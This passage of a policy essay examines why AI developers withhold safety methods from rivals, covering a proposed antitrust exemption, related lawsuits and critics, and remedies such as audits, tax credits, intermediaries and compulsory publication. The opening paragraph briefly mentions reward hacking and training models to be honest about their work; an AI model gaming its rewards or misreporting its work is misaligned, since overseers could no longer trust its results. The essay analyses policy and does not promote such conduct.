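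Those conditions suit a biological weapons filter but would be hard to apply to a method that prevents reward hacking. A company receiving the method would want it both to control its models and to sell better coding agents, and it couldn't train a model to be honest about its work only when safety was at stake. The exemption would therefore be least certain for methods with both safety and commercial uses. Relaxing the purpose test would fix that, but it would also let companies help each other with ordinary product development by calling it safety work.

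The bill's progress is unclear. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Congress had folded it into the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured an exemption in that bill earlier in the year, but the headline used only the word "sought". An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June used similar wording and would also have required notice to the Federal Trade Commission. According to ArcaMax, Representative Lori Trahan's draft federal framework would take a more limited step, extending until 2035 a 2015 law that protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats.

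On September 18, 2026, three days after Lehane disclosed the talks, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The suit concerns slowing development, not exchanging safety methods. But it supports Felstead's point that a company can be sued over cooperation that regulators haven't challenged. New guidance from the agencies would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing.

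Opponents of an exemption suspect the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name" and complained that the largest developers wanted to set safety standards for everyone else. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be deeply suspicious of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported similar criticism from the administration.

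This is the fear that companies will raise their rivals' costs, and private sharing could make it worse. Suppose three leading developers exchange a safeguard, tell regulators that it works, and keep it from Cohere. If the government then requires the safeguard, the three can comply but Cohere can't. The Banks–Schiff bill explicitly doesn't permit boycotts, but it doesn't require companies to offer their methods to anyone outside the group. Adding a condition that they offer these methods, at least to developers able to keep them secure, would answer part of Gomez's objection.

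Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that any rules Congress wrote would soon be obsolete, and that agencies could correct their guidance more easily. The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the answers are weaker evidence of what these experts think about sharing safety techniques.

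New guidance may be the most likely outcome. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, and the two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them.

### Is antitrust law the real obstacle?

Antitrust law can't explain why a company doesn't publish a safety method, because a company can post a paper on its website without making an agreement with its rivals or even speaking to them. Anthropic published its constitutional AI method this way, and Google did the same with its text watermark.

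Antitrust law is a better explanation for withholding when publication would be dangerous but private sharing would help. One example is the training data for a filter against biological weapons, which a careful competitor could use. Antitrust law could also explain why researchers don't informally help each other with the practical details that papers leave out. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks and test data, so their lawyers have found some way to approve this.

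The best evidence that AI companies sincerely fear antitrust law is their caution about cooperating against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distillation and badly want to cooperate on the problem. But Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that because of antitrust concerns, the forum's members had been cautious even in discussing how to detect distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Companies lose money from distillation, so they have no obvious reason to invent an excuse for tolerating it.

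However, Meserole was speaking while Congress considered an exemption, which gave him a reason to emphasize the problem. To prevent distillation, several companies can also end up refusing the same customers, which looks more like a boycott than exchanging safety techniques does. Just Security's article also calls for some caution because its authors helped the sponsors with the bill. They call antitrust fear a central factor but concede that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

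Antitrust law is probably a real obstacle to a joint pause, a moderate one to quick private exchanges and hardly any obstacle to publication. Companies could show how much antitrust law concerns them by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan for sharing methods. Such reviews often take months, which is too slow for an emergency but acceptable for an arrangement meant to last for years. If the department approved a plan and the companies still shared only information about threats, antitrust law would be a much less convincing explanation for withholding their methods.

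### What would make sharing worthwhile

An antitrust exemption reduces the legal risk of sharing but does not change the profit from secrecy. In the earlier example of a firm that expected a new rule, publication was worth $40 million. Secrecy was worth $90 million if the firm would be the only one able to comply for four months, and $47.5 million if it would be the only one for half a month and there was a ratchet cost. A remedy would therefore have to make up a difference of $50 million in the first case and $7.5 million in the second.

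**Audits of unpublished work** could reveal that a developer was using an effective safeguard it hadn't published, and the developer might then lose some goodwill among customers and researchers. A loss worth $10 million would change the decision in the second case but not in the first. The federal audit proposals focus on whether a model is safe, so auditors would need separate instructions to ask what the company had withheld. Some developers might do less safety research if every project could lead to an awkward question, though others would want credit for theirs.

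**Tax relief** would pay companies for some of the advantage they give up by publishing. It would have to depend on publication, unlike the existing American research credit, which a company can claim for work it keeps secret. Even with a well-designed credit, much of the money would go to methods that companies were going to publish anyway. Suppose developers have ten methods and would publish seven without help. They would need at least $7.5 million each to publish two of the others, and $50 million to publish the last. A credit of $10 million per published method would cost $90 million and bring out two extra methods, at $45 million each, while the most valuable one would stay secret.

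**A trusted intermediary** could hold methods that are too sensitive to publish and pass them to developers that can protect them. The Frontier Model Forum already does something like this, but a member can take part without contributing its best work. A stricter intermediary could give each company access in proportion to what it had shared. In the earlier example of four developers facing a common danger, the inventor kept its method because secrecy was worth $60 million and publication $40 million. It would share through the intermediary if access to the others' methods was worth more than the $20 million difference. A company well behind the leader would probably find this exchange attractive. The leader would gain the least and give up the most, so it might stay out.

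**Compulsory publication** would stop developers from withholding methods, but it would also reduce the reward for inventing them. If the method in the first case came from a project costing $60 million, the developer would gain $30 million overall by keeping it private. If it had to publish at once, it would lose $20 million, so it would do better not to start the project. The same law would give it access to its rivals' methods, but it would get those even if it did no research itself. Delaying publication would preserve some of the reward, although a delay longer than the lead time would achieve nothing.

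Compulsory publication would also give companies the reason richbc described for calling safety research something else. Tax relief would instead encourage them to present ordinary product work as safety research. Combining the two would help a little, because companies would have to publish any project for which they claimed the tax credit. But they would not claim it for their most valuable methods.

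A better test might be whether a company relies on a safeguard to show that its model is safe. If it tells a regulator that a model is safe enough to release because of a particular safeguard, the law could require it to disclose how that safeguard works, whatever the company calls the research. The company could avoid disclosure only by not citing the safeguard as evidence. Methods that companies had developed but didn't use would remain hidden, including expensive ones they might be embarrassed to reveal.

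American pesticide law shows how a government can require sharing and still have the inventor paid. A company that submits safety data on a new pesticide gets ten years in which competitors need its permission to rely on the data. For some years after that, competitors may rely on the data if they offer to pay, and an arbitrator sets the price if the companies can't agree. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for using or revealing trade secrets it had promised to protect. The Court did not extend this to data that a company had submitted knowing others could use it. A law on AI methods would therefore be safer from such claims if it applied only to future work.

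Ten years would be far too long for AI, where a lead may last six months, but paying the inventor could still work. In the first case, three rivals that each paid $17 million would give the inventor $51 million, slightly more than it lost by sharing. The rivals might think that worth paying to avoid four months out of the market. An arbitrator would still have to estimate the value of a method that nobody had sold, and the inventor would have an incentive to exaggerate it.
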